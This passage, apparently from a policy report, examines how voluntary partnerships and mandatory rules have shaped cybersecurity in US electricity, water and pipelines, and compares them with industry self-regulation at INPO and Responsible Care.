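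Early in the program, just over 26 utilities took part. HSToday later reported that participants served 75 per cent of US electricity customers, and E-ISAC's chief executive now puts the share above 90 per cent (Ball 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*). Participation is an unusually informative measure of activity because each participant supplies data simply by being connected, but it does not measure how many intruders the analysts find or miss.

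Cost kept many small utilities out of the program. In E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*, Mark Weatherford, a former Homeland Security official, said they probably could not join until it became affordable or subsidised. Since 2018 the Department of Energy has supported smaller participants, mostly municipal utilities and cooperatives, through CRISP +30. The subsidy alone cost about $3 million a year.

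Weatherford added that experts did not generally regard these utilities as a threat to the high-voltage grid, so large companies have little reason to pay for them. The government has a stronger reason, since some of these utilities supply military sites in remote areas. E-ISAC also posts the indicators CRISP produces on its members' portal, so utilities outside the program can use them and, in effect, benefit for free from what the larger utilities and the government pay for.

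The best evidence that CRISP works concerns Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that tries to keep hidden access to American infrastructure for possible use in a future conflict. Ball testified that CRISP began reporting on the group to its participants and the Department of Energy in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA described it publicly. That lead is a real advantage, and commercial services may not have offered it. But the group had been active since mid-2021, and Ball did not say how many utilities acted on the reports or found the intruders on their networks.

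CRISP's sensors watch the networks that carry email and office work, but not the separate control systems that open circuit breakers and regulate generators. An attacker who wants to cut the power must eventually affect those control systems. The Department of Energy (2023) described a pilot project to combine data from both kinds of network.

### Practising for a severe attack

Every two years, E-ISAC holds GridEx, which it describes as the largest grid security exercise in North America. For two days, utilities and their partners work through the same simulated emergency from their own sites, using their own response plans. Senior executives and officials then discuss the decisions they would have to make in such a crisis. NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* explains that the 2023 exercise tested the operational and policy measures needed to restore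 the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack.

This kind of exercise can reveal that two organisations each expect the other to act, or that their phones depend on the power they are trying to restore. It does not test whether a utility's defences would keep an attacker out, because the scenario assumes they have already failed.

Attendance at GridEx has gone up and down. In 2023 more than 15,000 people took part, but they came from only 252 organisations, the lowest number since 2013 according to RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report*. The American Public Power Association reported more than 370 organisations in November 2025, a rise of 48 per cent. SecurityWeek attributed the increase partly to new ways of participating, and E-ISAC said that 70 per cent more small and medium-sized utilities had joined. Attendance doesn't measure how secure the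 grid is, but the wider reach is useful because small utilities are the least likely to run such an exercise by themselves.

The changes that utilities and agencies make after an exercise are better evidence. Earlier exercises exposed weaknesses in communications planning, and E-ISAC and the council's secretariat responded by reviewing the tools that support the council's emergency procedures and recommending improvements. According to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026), the March 2026 report on the 2025 exercise again identified shortcomings, this time in a scenario with a sporting event, drones and military threats. It would be useful to measure how often a weakness found in one exercise recurs in the next.

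### Mandatory standards behind the partnership

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit regulator that the industry created. It develops and enforces reliability standards under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and utilities that violate them can be fined. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover security and require operators of the high-voltage system to rank computer systems by the harm their failure could cause, control access to them, install software fixes, train staff, prepare for incidents, protect important substations and manage risks from suppliers.

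FERC estimates that reporting and paperwork for these duties take about 833,000 hours and $64.4 million a year, according to PolicyRisk's summary of a 2026 federal notice. This excludes the cost of the security measures themselves.

NERC also issues alerts about specific dangers, such as the Log4j software flaw. At higher alert levels, it can require companies to report their progress on the recommended fixes. Companies might ignore an ordinary bulletin, but the reporting requirement puts pressure on them to act because they would have to tell their regulator if they had done nothing.

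A small survey suggests how much difference compulsion makes. In 2013 two members of Congress, Edward Markey and Henry Waxman, published utilities' answers about measures against Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. NERC had made some of the measures mandatory and left others voluntary. Ballou and colleagues give the proportion of responding utilities that said they had adopted each kind:

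| Owner | Mandatory measures | Voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned | 91% | 21% |
| Municipal or cooperative | 83% | 44% |
| Federal | 80% | 62.5% |

The comparison is useful because both columns cover the same industry and threat. The gap is widest among investor-owned companies, which answer to shareholders.

Only 36 utilities answered the question about voluntary measures, however, and 13 had adopted them. The table's percentages are consistent with 4 of 19 investor-owned utilities, 4 of 9 municipal or cooperative ones, and 5 of 8 federal ones. Utilities also had a reason to overstate their compliance with the mandatory measures, because otherwise they would have had to admit any violation to Congress. Some may have judged the voluntary measures unnecessary for their equipment. The survey is decent evidence that rules lead utilities to act where advice does not, but it doesn't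 show whether those actions stopped any attacks.

People who work under mandatory security rules often doubt that compliance improves security. *Keeping America Safe* (Brenner, 2017) reported on workshops that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held with experts from four industries, including electricity. Participants overwhelmingly saw a gap between complying with mandatory rules and improving security. They had an interest in lighter regulation, but their view is compatible with the survey, because a company can pass an audit and still neglect weaknesses that an attacker would exploit.

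The standards also leave out most of the local networks that carry power from the high-voltage system to homes, so the partnership has much weaker rules to fall back on there. The ESCC says securing these networks is a bigger problem than ever, as companies make them more automated and connected.

### How customers pay for security

Utilities have another advantage over most industries, which is that they can often pass the cost of security on to customers who have no other supplier. A state commission usually sets an investor-owned utility's prices so that its yearly revenue, R, covers its approved costs:

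R = O + D + rB,

where O is operating costs and taxes, D is depreciation, B is the value of the capital it has invested, and r is the rate of return the commission allows.

A hypothetical utility with a million customers spends $10 million on secure equipment with a ten-year life. If the commission approves the purchase and allows a return of 8 per cent, the utility may collect an extra $1.8 million in the first year, or $1.80 per customer. Of this, $1 million covers depreciation and $800,000 is the return. If the utility instead spends $1 million a year on analysts, it can recover that amount but earns no return on it. The formula therefore makes equipment more attractive to shareholders than the staff time that information sharing depends on.

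Recovering costs from customers changes a utility's incentive to cooperate. The average member of the mutual-aid scheme gained $45,000 from a contribution of $1 million, far too little to justify the expense. If customers covered 96 per cent of the contribution, the utility would pay only $40,000 and gain $5,000 overall. Public power utilities and cooperatives have no outside shareholders, so their customers bear the cost directly.

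In practice a commission may reject a security expense, or approve it only years later. Many of the electricity and telecommunications participants in Brenner's workshops believed that regulation either impeded investment in security or failed to encourage it. Brenner recommended that the energy secretary and state commissioners examine how utility regulation affects such investment, which suggests that the question was still unsettled.

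E-ISAC has a more dependable source of money than FS-ISAC, which relies on membership fees that vary by tier. NERC funds E-ISAC through assessments on the industry, which electricity consumers ultimately pay for, and general membership is free. A compulsory charge stops companies from leaving others to pay for the analysts, although members can still read the reports without contributing any of their own.

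### An ISAC inside the standards body

E-ISAC has been part of NERC since 1999. A company that reports an intrusion to E-ISAC is therefore telling a division of the organisation that could fine it for the weakness the intruder used.

Interviewees told Brooks and colleagues that company lawyers "on occasion" advise against sharing certain information with E-ISAC because of liability. The lawyers were concerned that E-ISAC is part of NERC, which answers to FERC. Ballou and colleagues had heard much the same in 2015. The ISAC's representative told them that companies feared their reports would be used against them, and someone from a local power company said that it acted on the warnings it received but deliberately did not send its own information to the government.

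Ball replies that E-ISAC is "organizationally isolated" from NERC's enforcement staff and that both follow a strict code of conduct. Companies choose what to share and can share it anonymously. He presents the separation as the basis of a culture of trust.

The separation probably prevents the most obvious abuse, in which an analyst hands a company's report to an investigator. But it may not satisfy a cautious lawyer, who has to consider what FERC could demand from NERC as well as what NERC's staff intend. Ball also said that general trends seen by E-ISAC can inform changes to the mandatory standards, so a company that reports a problem may escape punishment but still help bring about a new rule that it must pay to follow.

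How much information companies withhold for this reason is unknown. The two studies rely on a small number of interviews, and neither counts the reports that lawyers stopped. But the same complaint came up eight years apart, and one of the people who made it worked for the ISAC and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Closeness to a regulator probably discourages some sharing, though the evidence does not show that it discourages most of it.

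Brooks and colleagues think E-ISAC would probably lose important funding and relationships if it moved out of NERC. Companies can also work with the Department of Energy, which leads the government's side of the partnership but does not regulate the sector. CRISP helps too, because a utility that has connected its sensors has less opportunity to withhold what they record.

Fear of regulators seems to have mattered more to E-ISAC than the lapse of the 2015 information-sharing law. Ball told Congress in December 2025 that the lapse had no immediate negative consequences for E-ISAC's operations. He was asking Congress to renew the law, so he had good reason to mention any harm.

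### Evidence of better security

The strongest claim for the sector, which Ball repeated in his December 2025 testimony, is that no cyber attack has yet caused a loss of electricity supply in North America. This is a security outcome, but it is hard to credit to the partnership because the mandatory standards, the utilities' own spending and the attackers' restraint could each explain it.

Attackers may well be holding back. Volt Typhoon seeks lasting access so that it can cause disruption later, so the power would stay on whether defenders had removed the group or never noticed it. Less patient attackers have already interrupted supply by physical means, though Ball described the effects as local.

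Some evidence suggests that members use what E-ISAC sends them. It circulated details of false identities that North Korean workers used to apply for remote technology jobs, and some members reported receiving applications from the same people. Ball did not say whether any company had rejected an applicant because of a warning.

Some of the utilities that help fund this work want better evidence of its benefits. In July 2026 the American Public Power Association (2026) and two other public power groups commented on NERC's draft budget, under which its assessments would rise from $78 million in 2022 to $153 million in 2029. They asked NERC to state what improvements it expected from major investments and how it would evaluate them, so that a larger budget would bring real value and "not simply expanded activity". They also suggested that NERC's threat intelligence work might duplicate that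 of federal agencies.

The three groups want lower bills for their members. They did not claim that E-ISAC was ineffective, and they said they did not oppose more spending where reliability and security needs justified it. But they know the partnership well, because they represent owners who sit on the chief executives' council and take part in GridEx, and they were still asking NERC to define how it would measure success.

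## Partnership without binding cyber rules in water and pipelines

Electricity companies share information voluntarily but must also meet security standards. Water utilities and pipeline companies had the same kind of partnership without mandatory standards. Pipeline companies worked under voluntary guidelines until 2021, and federal efforts to improve cybersecurity at water utilities were still voluntary in 2026.

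The two sectors are otherwise very different. Tens of thousands of mostly small, local systems supply the country's water, while a single pipeline company can carry much of a region's fuel. If size and organisation could replace binding rules, pipeline companies should have been ready for a serious attack even if water utilities were not.

### Thousands of small water systems

Brooks and colleagues count about 52,000 drinking water systems and 16,000 wastewater systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 customers. NAWC (2026), the trade association for private water companies, compares the 52,000 drinking water systems with 3,300 electric utilities and says more than half of the water systems serve just a few hundred customers. Its members buy small systems, so it has a reason to stress fragmentation, but federal figures support its description.

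GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) gives a much higher total of about 170,000 systems because it includes places such as schools and campgrounds that run their own supply. About 80 per cent of the systems that serve communities all year round have fewer than 3,300 users each, and together they supply only about 8 per cent of the population. Fewer than 1 per cent of these year-round systems serve more than 100,000 people. Similarly, the smallest 79 per cent of wastewater plants treat the sewage of about 10 per cent of the population.

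Water is one of the most fragmented sectors by number of utilities, but much less so by number of people served. A few hundred large utilities could protect a large part of the population by protecting themselves. They have less reason to pay to protect small utilities, because a city can usually keep supplying water when a distant town's treatment plant fails, whereas banks need each other's payments.

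Security is expensive for small systems because much of the cost does not shrink with the number of customers. A specialist whose time costs $50,000 a year would cost 5 cents a person in a city of a million and $50 a person in a town of 1,000. Officials told GAO that raising water bills can be difficult or impossible where customers are already struggling to pay, and that some towns are losing population. Small and medium-sized systems generally do not employ cybersecurity professionals, relying instead on outside contractors or on operators with little or no cybersecurity training.

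### Low membership at a low price

The sector's ISAC, WaterISAC, dates from 2002. AMWA, the association of large public water utilities, manages it. In a letter to two members of Congress, AMWA (2025) and four other associations wrote that only 640 systems belonged to WaterISAC, or about 1 per cent of community drinking water systems. The true number may be lower. When membership passed 600 the year before, WaterISAC (2024) reported that a little over 70 per cent of members were utilities and the rest were government agencies, consultants and other organisations. If that proportion held, 640 members would include only about 450 utilities.

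WaterISAC also estimated that its members served 231 million people, nearly 70 per cent of the US population. The large utilities joined but most small ones did not, as we would expect from Olson's argument about uneven burdens.

Membership fees explain only part of this. According to WaterISAC's *Membership* page, a utility serving 3,300 people or fewer pays $115 a year, while a combined water and wastewater utility serving a million or more pays $8,910. Sector officials told GAO that some smaller systems could not afford to join. In their letter, the associations supported a bill to subsidise the fees and noted that Congress had already authorised a programme to widen membership of the electricity ISAC. Paying the $115 fee for each of the roughly 41,600 smallest community systems would cost about $4.8 million a year, a small sum for the federal government.

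The larger cost is probably the time of someone who can understand a warning and act on it. Utilities have also been slow to accept free help, such as CISA's offer to scan a water system's internet-facing equipment for weaknesses and send a weekly report. A CISA official told GAO that outreach at conferences and other events had brought in more than 50 new systems, but the total was still only 181 in September 2023, up from 130 in December 2022.

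The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), both the sector risk management agency and the regulator for water, also offers training and assessments. WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* reports that EPA found weaknesses at 277 systems that year and worked with the utilities to eliminate 350 of those weaknesses. The table compares the reach of these services, assuming the sector has about 68,000 systems.

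| Service | Systems reached | Share of sector | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaterISAC membership, March 2025 | 640 | 0.9% | AMWA |
| CISA's free scanning, September 2023 | 181 | 0.3% | GAO |
| EPA's contractor assessments, to March 2024 | 191 | 0.3% | GAO |
| EPA's training, from late 2021 to early 2024 | Over 3,000 | About 4% | GAO |
| Weaknesses found with EPA's help, 2025 | 277 | 0.4% | WaterWorld |

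Most of these figures measure activity, and the training figure is the weakest because an employee can attend a session and change nothing. EPA's 2025 work is closer to a security outcome, since removing a weakness makes at least one kind of attack harder. But the count is EPA's own and covers a tiny part of the sector.

### Active associations and weak security

Lack of organisation cannot explain this record. Brooks and colleagues describe water's trade associations as strong but rate the sector as one of the weakest in cybersecurity. As early as 2008, a working group of the sector coordinating council produced a plan for securing control systems, with support from the American Water Works Association (AWWA), and updated it in 2013 and 2017. The associations also offer online training, a library of technical documents and advice on good practice.

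Years later, CISA's regional advisers told GAO that many utilities still lacked basic protections such as changing default passwords and keeping software up to date. In 2021 the sector coordinating council surveyed utilities and received 606 responses. Respondents identified building a cybersecurity culture as a major challenge. The survey was voluntary, and utilities with no interest in cybersecurity were probably less likely to answer, so security across the sector may have been worse than the responses suggested.

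Attackers do not always choose targets by size, but industry officials told GAO that some operators thought nobody would attack a small or rural system. In November 2023 a group affiliated with Iran broke into one brand of programmable logic controller, a small computer that runs equipment such as pumps. The attackers could reach these devices over the internet and probably exploited weak passwords. One victim, a Pennsylvania water authority, shut off the affected pumps and kept the water flowing by operating them manually.

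Any utility with the same device and weak password was exposed, so the threat was widely shared, though many operators did not see it that way. A warning about the device could have protected a small utility at almost no cost if someone there had read it and known how to change the password.

Other incidents had little to do with a lack of threat information. AWWA (2023) cites cases in California and Kansas in which former employees or contractors interfered with water systems using login details that the utilities should have cancelled. An AWWA official called both incidents preventable. Routinely closing the accounts of people who leave would have been enough to prevent them, without an ISAC alert.

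The strong associations that helped the sector distribute advice have also used their influence to resist measuring whether it worked. In 2015 GAO recommended that EPA develop measures of the sector's progress on cybersecurity. EPA officials replied that associations and utilities opposed developing and collecting such measures voluntarily, and in December 2023 the officials said they had no workable way to get the data.

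### EPA's attempt to require cyber checks

Federal law requires community drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyberattacks, and prepare emergency plans. The requirement covers more than 10,000 systems. But the law sets no minimum defences, does not require EPA to approve the assessments, and leaves out wastewater systems.

In 2014 EPA concluded that it already had the legal authority to set cybersecurity requirements for drinking water and wastewater. It chose a voluntary approach but said it could reconsider if the partnership failed to get key security practices widely adopted.

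EPA changed course in March 2023. States periodically inspect drinking water systems to check that their equipment and operations can supply safe water. These inspections are called sanitary surveys. In a memorandum, EPA told the states that existing regulations already required the surveys, or an equivalent process, to cover the cybersecurity of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Interpreting an old regulation is quicker than writing a new one, which requires public notice, but it gave opponents an obvious legal objection.

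The water associations had asked EPA in January to drop the plan, before it issued the memorandum. NACWA, an association of wastewater utilities, summarises the dispute in *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023). Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court, arguing that it was a new rule issued without the required public notice. AWWA and the National Rural Water Association joined the case and asked the court to suspend the memorandum, which it did in July.

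EPA withdrew the memorandum on 11 October 2023, seven months after issuing it. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, Fox (2023) told state officials that EPA still considered good cybersecurity practices essential and encouraged them to do the checks voluntarily. The appeals court had suspended the memorandum while the case continued, so the withdrawal left the question of EPA's powers unsettled.

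Not all states filled the gap. When their association asked them that month how they were approaching water cybersecurity, 25 responded. GAO puts the share of these that had no programme but were considering one at about a third in one part of its report and about half in another. Two of the five states whose officials GAO interviewed had developed cybersecurity requirements or were developing them.

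### The associations' alternative

The associations objected to the method more than to the aim. AWWA said that sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job", and NACWA reported that the associations expected the surveys to be ineffective and to burden both utilities and states. The concern is reasonable, because an inspector who knows wells and filters may know little about computer networks. Inspections every three years could also miss weaknesses that appear between visits.

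Confidentiality is another difficulty. EPA officials told GAO that if EPA took possession of utilities' risk assessments outside an enforcement case, it might have to release them under freedom-of-information law. Attackers could then use the assessments to find a utility's weaknesses.

AWWA and the National Rural Water Association proposed a system like electricity's, in which an industry-created body writes the standards and a federal agency oversees that body. AWWA (2026) still supports a bill to create such a body for water under EPA oversight. This system would be binding, so the associations were open to more than voluntary measures. But Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, reports that Republicans and the industry have long fought cybersecurity standards for water utilities.

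The main weakness of the associations' position is that the body they preferred did not exist when they helped to stop EPA's memorandum. Nearly three years later they were still asking Congress to create it, and in the meantime utilities had only voluntary advice. EPA shares the blame, since the associations complained that it had not engaged with them properly, and Brooks and colleagues found that the two sides had no mechanism for working out standards together.

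### New attacks in 2026

In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Hinchman (2026) testified to Congress for GAO in May that efforts to improve the water sector's cybersecurity were still voluntary. By then, EPA had completed the risk assessment and plan that GAO had asked for. It had also reviewed its legal powers and reported significant limits on what it could require of wastewater systems and small drinking water systems, a much more cautious view than it took in 2014.

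Voluntary programmes also depend on government staff to run them. The administration's budget request for 2027 would cut funding for CISA's engagement with industry and other agencies by about 65 per cent. It would also cut funding for infrastructure assessments and related work by about 42 per cent from the 2026 level.

MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Would Expand EPA’s Cyber Authority Over Water Systems* reports that attackers then hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. In July, federal agencies warned utilities about a growing threat. Agencies had already warned the sector in April that Iran-affiliated groups were targeting equipment commonly used at water systems.

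On 5 August AWWA wrote to congressional leaders asking for money, better information sharing, a programme to encourage WaterISAC membership, and regulation that its members would help to design. Five days later, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar announced the Water Cyber Shield Act. Under the bill, EPA could assess utilities and order them to correct serious weaknesses. The agency would also write tiered standards that gave small systems more flexibility. The bill would authorise another $300 million a year for cybersecurity improvements and extend federal incident-reporting duties to publicly owned systems now exempt.

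Despite the earlier court fight, both proposals combine federal money with binding requirements. EPA would write the standards under the senators' bill, while AWWA wants an independent body to write them.

### Money and rules in the water sector

Water's weak security seems to result from both a lack of money and a lack of rules, and we cannot separate their effects with the available evidence. Utilities must replace lead pipes, remove certain industrial chemicals and keep old equipment running. Government and industry officials told GAO that utilities fund other work ahead of cybersecurity because cybersecurity is voluntary. Utilities might therefore spend a larger budget on pipes unless a rule or a grant condition directed the money to cybersecurity.

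If a rule came without money, a small town that had to hire a security contractor might postpone replacing its lead pipes, which could leave the people who drink the water worse off. Congress turned down EPA's request for a $25 million cybersecurity grant programme in the 2023 budget. EPA has since announced $11.75 million for protection against both cyberattacks and extreme weather, but this money supports ten projects at midsize and large systems, an average of more than $1 million each. The smallest systems need help the most, and there are far too many of them to give each a grant of that size.

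Researchers could compare utilities of similar size in states with and without cybersecurity requirements to help determine whether the lack of rules or the lack of money matters more. If small utilities improved under state rules without extra funds, the lack of rules would seem more important, but if they improved only where grants came with the rules, the lack of money would. This comparison needs consistent data on utilities' defences, which the associations declined to collect.

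### Voluntary guidelines for pipelines

Pipelines span two sectors. The companies that own them belong to the transport sector, led by the Department of Transportation and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), while the fuel inside them belongs to the energy sector, led by the Department of Energy. Oil and gas companies have their own coordinating council, ISAC and trade associations within the energy sector, so the industry had places to meet.

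TSA issued voluntary security guidelines for pipeline companies and offered to assess their defences. Its knowledge of a company's security depended partly on whether the company agreed to an assessment.

GAO repeatedly criticised TSA's work. In 2009 it reported that TSA had gathered information on threats, weaknesses and possible consequences but had not combined it to assess the risk to pipelines or other forms of transport. Without such an assessment, an agency cannot easily tell which companies most need its attention. In the title of a December 2018 report, GAO called for action on "significant weaknesses" in TSA's management of its pipeline security programme. These criticisms concern the agency more than the companies, so they do not show how many operators followed the guidelines.

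Operators also faced problems that neither guidelines nor information sharing could easily solve. At workshops in 2015 and 2016 that Brenner reported on, people from the oil and gas industry stressed that the hardware and software they bought was too complex and not secure enough. Suppliers found it profitable to sell cheap, general-purpose products to many industries, with features that a pipeline did not need and an attacker could use. Even a large company could do little to change this on its own.

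### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On 7 May 2021 DarkSide, a criminal gang based in Russia, attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial carried nearly half of the petrol and jet fuel used on the East Coast.

The gang attacked Colonial's corporate networks, not the control systems that move fuel. Colonial shut down the whole pipeline and kept it offline for several days. The company said it could not confirm whether the ransomware might endanger the control systems, and it was also unable to bill its customers.

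TSA told Congress that, before the attack, Colonial had taken part in reviews of its corporate security and critical facilities but had declined several offers of physical and cybersecurity assessments. A count of companies that worked with TSA would still have included Colonial, which is another reason to distrust activity measures.

An assessment might have found the weakness that DarkSide used, or shown that Colonial needed a better way to check whether an infection had spread to its control systems. We can't know whether the company would have acted on the advice. The case shows that a very large company could decline help in a voluntary system, but Colonial is only one operator, and others may have accepted every assessment TSA offered.

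Colonial had no legal duty to report the attack to the government. It did tell the FBI, but the news was slow to reach CISA and the transport agencies. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, testified that he did not think Colonial would have contacted his agency if the FBI had not done so.

Delays like these matter because CISA provides technical help to victims, and the lead agency for a sector is supposed to explain how a failure in one place will affect the rest. The company was only partly responsible, because the FBI could have passed the information on sooner.

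The White House chose the Department of Energy to coordinate the response. Brooks and colleagues say that by most accounts the Department did this well, while TSA and CISA appear to have had only marginal roles. The choice made sense because the immediate worry was fuel supply, but it meant that the government did not rely on the established pipeline partnership in the crisis.

### The turn to binding directives

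After the attack, TSA issued an emergency directive that required pipeline companies to report cyber incidents and name a central point of contact, which addressed the failure to tell the right agencies. Oil and gas associations objected that the first version was too prescriptive and, in places, technically infeasible. Some infrastructure security specialists agreed, so the objections reflected more than industry self-interest.

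A prescriptive rule specifies which measures a company must take, while a more flexible one sets a goal and lets the company decide how to reach it. The difference matters for equipment that has to run continuously. Water officials told GAO that operators sometimes skip security updates because installing them would interrupt service. If a rule required every update by a fixed date, a pipeline company could have to break the rule or stop the flow of fuel.

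TSA revised the directive several times with growing industry input and support, although they still disagreed on some points in mid-2023. TSA also obtained more funding from Congress. People in the industry told Brooks and colleagues that the transport agencies had a lot of catching up to do but were prioritizing security.

TSA and the pipeline companies therefore continued to cooperate under binding rules. The rules gave both sides something specific to negotiate, and the companies had a stronger reason to take part because they would have to follow the result. However, more workable rules and better relations do not by themselves mean that pipelines are more secure.

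Congress responded to the attack more slowly. In 2022 it passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but Hinchman testified in May 2026 that the government was still developing the detailed requirements. EPA officials had told GAO that the planned rules would exempt almost 80 per cent of water and wastewater systems.

### Why size was not enough

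Olson's argument implies that a company as large as Colonial would invest in defence, because it would bear much of the loss from an attack on its region's pipelines. But the earlier inequality includes only the losses of firms within the sector. Colonial's shutdown also threatened the drivers, airlines and other businesses that needed its fuel.

Suppose a security measure costs $5 million and would save a pipeline company $3 million and its customers $20 million. The company would lose $2 million by paying for the measure, so it would not buy it, even though the company and its customers together would gain $18 million. A company that owned every pipeline in the country would make the same choice if its own savings were still less than the cost. Concentration can stop firms from free-riding on one another, but it does not make them pay for harm to the public.

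The threat of regulation can change this calculation, but it does not seem to have been credible in either sector. During the voluntary years, TSA could issue emergency directives, and EPA believed from 2014 that it could set cybersecurity requirements for water. Colonial still declined TSA's assessments, and the water associations refused to help EPA measure progress, apparently expecting neither agency to respond with binding rules. TSA issued binding rules only after the fuel had stopped flowing, while EPA acted before any comparable disaster and had to withdraw its requirements.

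## Industry self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals

Pipeline companies and water utilities did too little to protect themselves when no regulator seemed likely to force them. Two older programmes, in nuclear power and chemicals, offer better evidence on whether companies can police one another instead. They dealt with accidents and pollution rather than attackers, but each was voluntary and followed a disaster that threatened its whole industry. Researchers have studied their results more closely than those of cyber partnerships because US agencies publish records of reactor shutdowns and factories' toxic emissions.

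### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and said the industry must also set and police its own. That December, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

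The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its account, *Changing Business as Usual*, describes an industry of 26 utilities running 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and at least a week writing its report. It examined maintenance and training, and watched operators handle emergencies on a simulator.

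INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, a grade that led to a shutdown. Each November, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the sites that had earned a 1. Executives sometimes offered to lend staff to a struggling plant, since an accident there would hurt them all.

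The grades also affected insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged less for well-rated sites. The insurer required utilities to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight. Membership was voluntary in law, and no utility had ever given it up, but one that did would have put its insurance at risk.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a reactor down. INPO met the NRC four times a year to discuss general trends and told it about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned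 the company's proposed recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

The oil spill commission regards Peach Bottom as the case that gave INPO its authority. INPO had already been inspecting plants for several years, with the same small group of utilities as members, but its criticism had much more effect once the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

### Rees on shared fate

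*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known explanation of INPO, treats the programme as a surprising success for self-regulation. In its account, another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public and the government against nuclear power everywhere, so even utilities with excellent plants had a reason to care how well the others ran theirs.

Rees describes the industry before 1979 as fragmented, with each utility behaving like an "island unto itself". The industry already had few utilities and a federal regulator. The accident made the utilities see how much they depended on one another. Like the slow start of FS-ISAC, this suggests that having few firms makes cooperation easier but is not enough to start it.

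Shared fate gave utilities a reason to create INPO, but each could still have hoped the others would do the expensive work. Inspections and grades made it harder for a utility to hide that it wasn't doing its share. Rees also recognised the government's importance, and in later work he called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", so he was not arguing that peer pressure can replace a regulator.

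### Reactor shutdowns before and after the accident

If the industry became safer, its reactors should have broken down less often. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) tested this in *Learning by Accident?* with records of 5,349 operating runs at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. A run lasts from when a reactor starts until it next shuts down. Most unplanned shutdowns begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram puts great stress on equipment and can turn one fault into several.

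A simple count of shutdowns would be misleading, because a reactor that is already out of service cannot have one. The three economists instead estimated the risk of an unplanned shutdown at each point in a run:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(a + bx).

Here h₀(t) is the basic risk after a reactor has run for t days, x stands for conditions such as the time since refuelling, and b measures their effect. Each plant has a separate value of a for each period. If that value falls by 0.7 from one period to the next, the plant's risk of an unplanned shutdown roughly halves.

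The risk fell substantially, mostly after 1985. The average run lasted 26 days in 1976–1979, 33 days in 1980–1985 and 53 days in 1986–1991. Operator error ended 9.9 per cent of runs in the first period and 4.8 per cent in the last. The plants that had been at greatest risk accounted for most of the improvement, while most of the others showed no significant change.

We would expect this if INPO's grades had put pressure on the weakest plants, but regulation improved over the same years. The NRC introduced new requirements for control rooms and training in the year after the accident, and inspected plants more closely. In the late 1980s it took the unprecedented step of keeping several plants shut for years. David and colleagues credit "NRC-led" efforts. The worst plants also had the most room to improve, and some may have just had bad luck in the first period.

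The shutdown data are good evidence that reactors ran more safely, but weak evidence of how much INPO contributed. By the end of 1980 every US utility that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined, so there are no non-members to compare with. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has criticised both INPO and the NRC for a lack of rigour in inspecting some plants, and has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

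### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies.

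Chemical companies were also hurt by one another's accidents. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports research by Andrew King and colleagues showing that after an accident at one company, share prices also fell at others with related operations. Jennifer Nash catalogued US trade associations' environmental codes and found that they appeared in industries the public and government saw as unsafe or untrustworthy.

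Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no required level of performance. A company could in theory have met the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices.

Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade it never expelled one for this reason.

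### Comparing members with non-members

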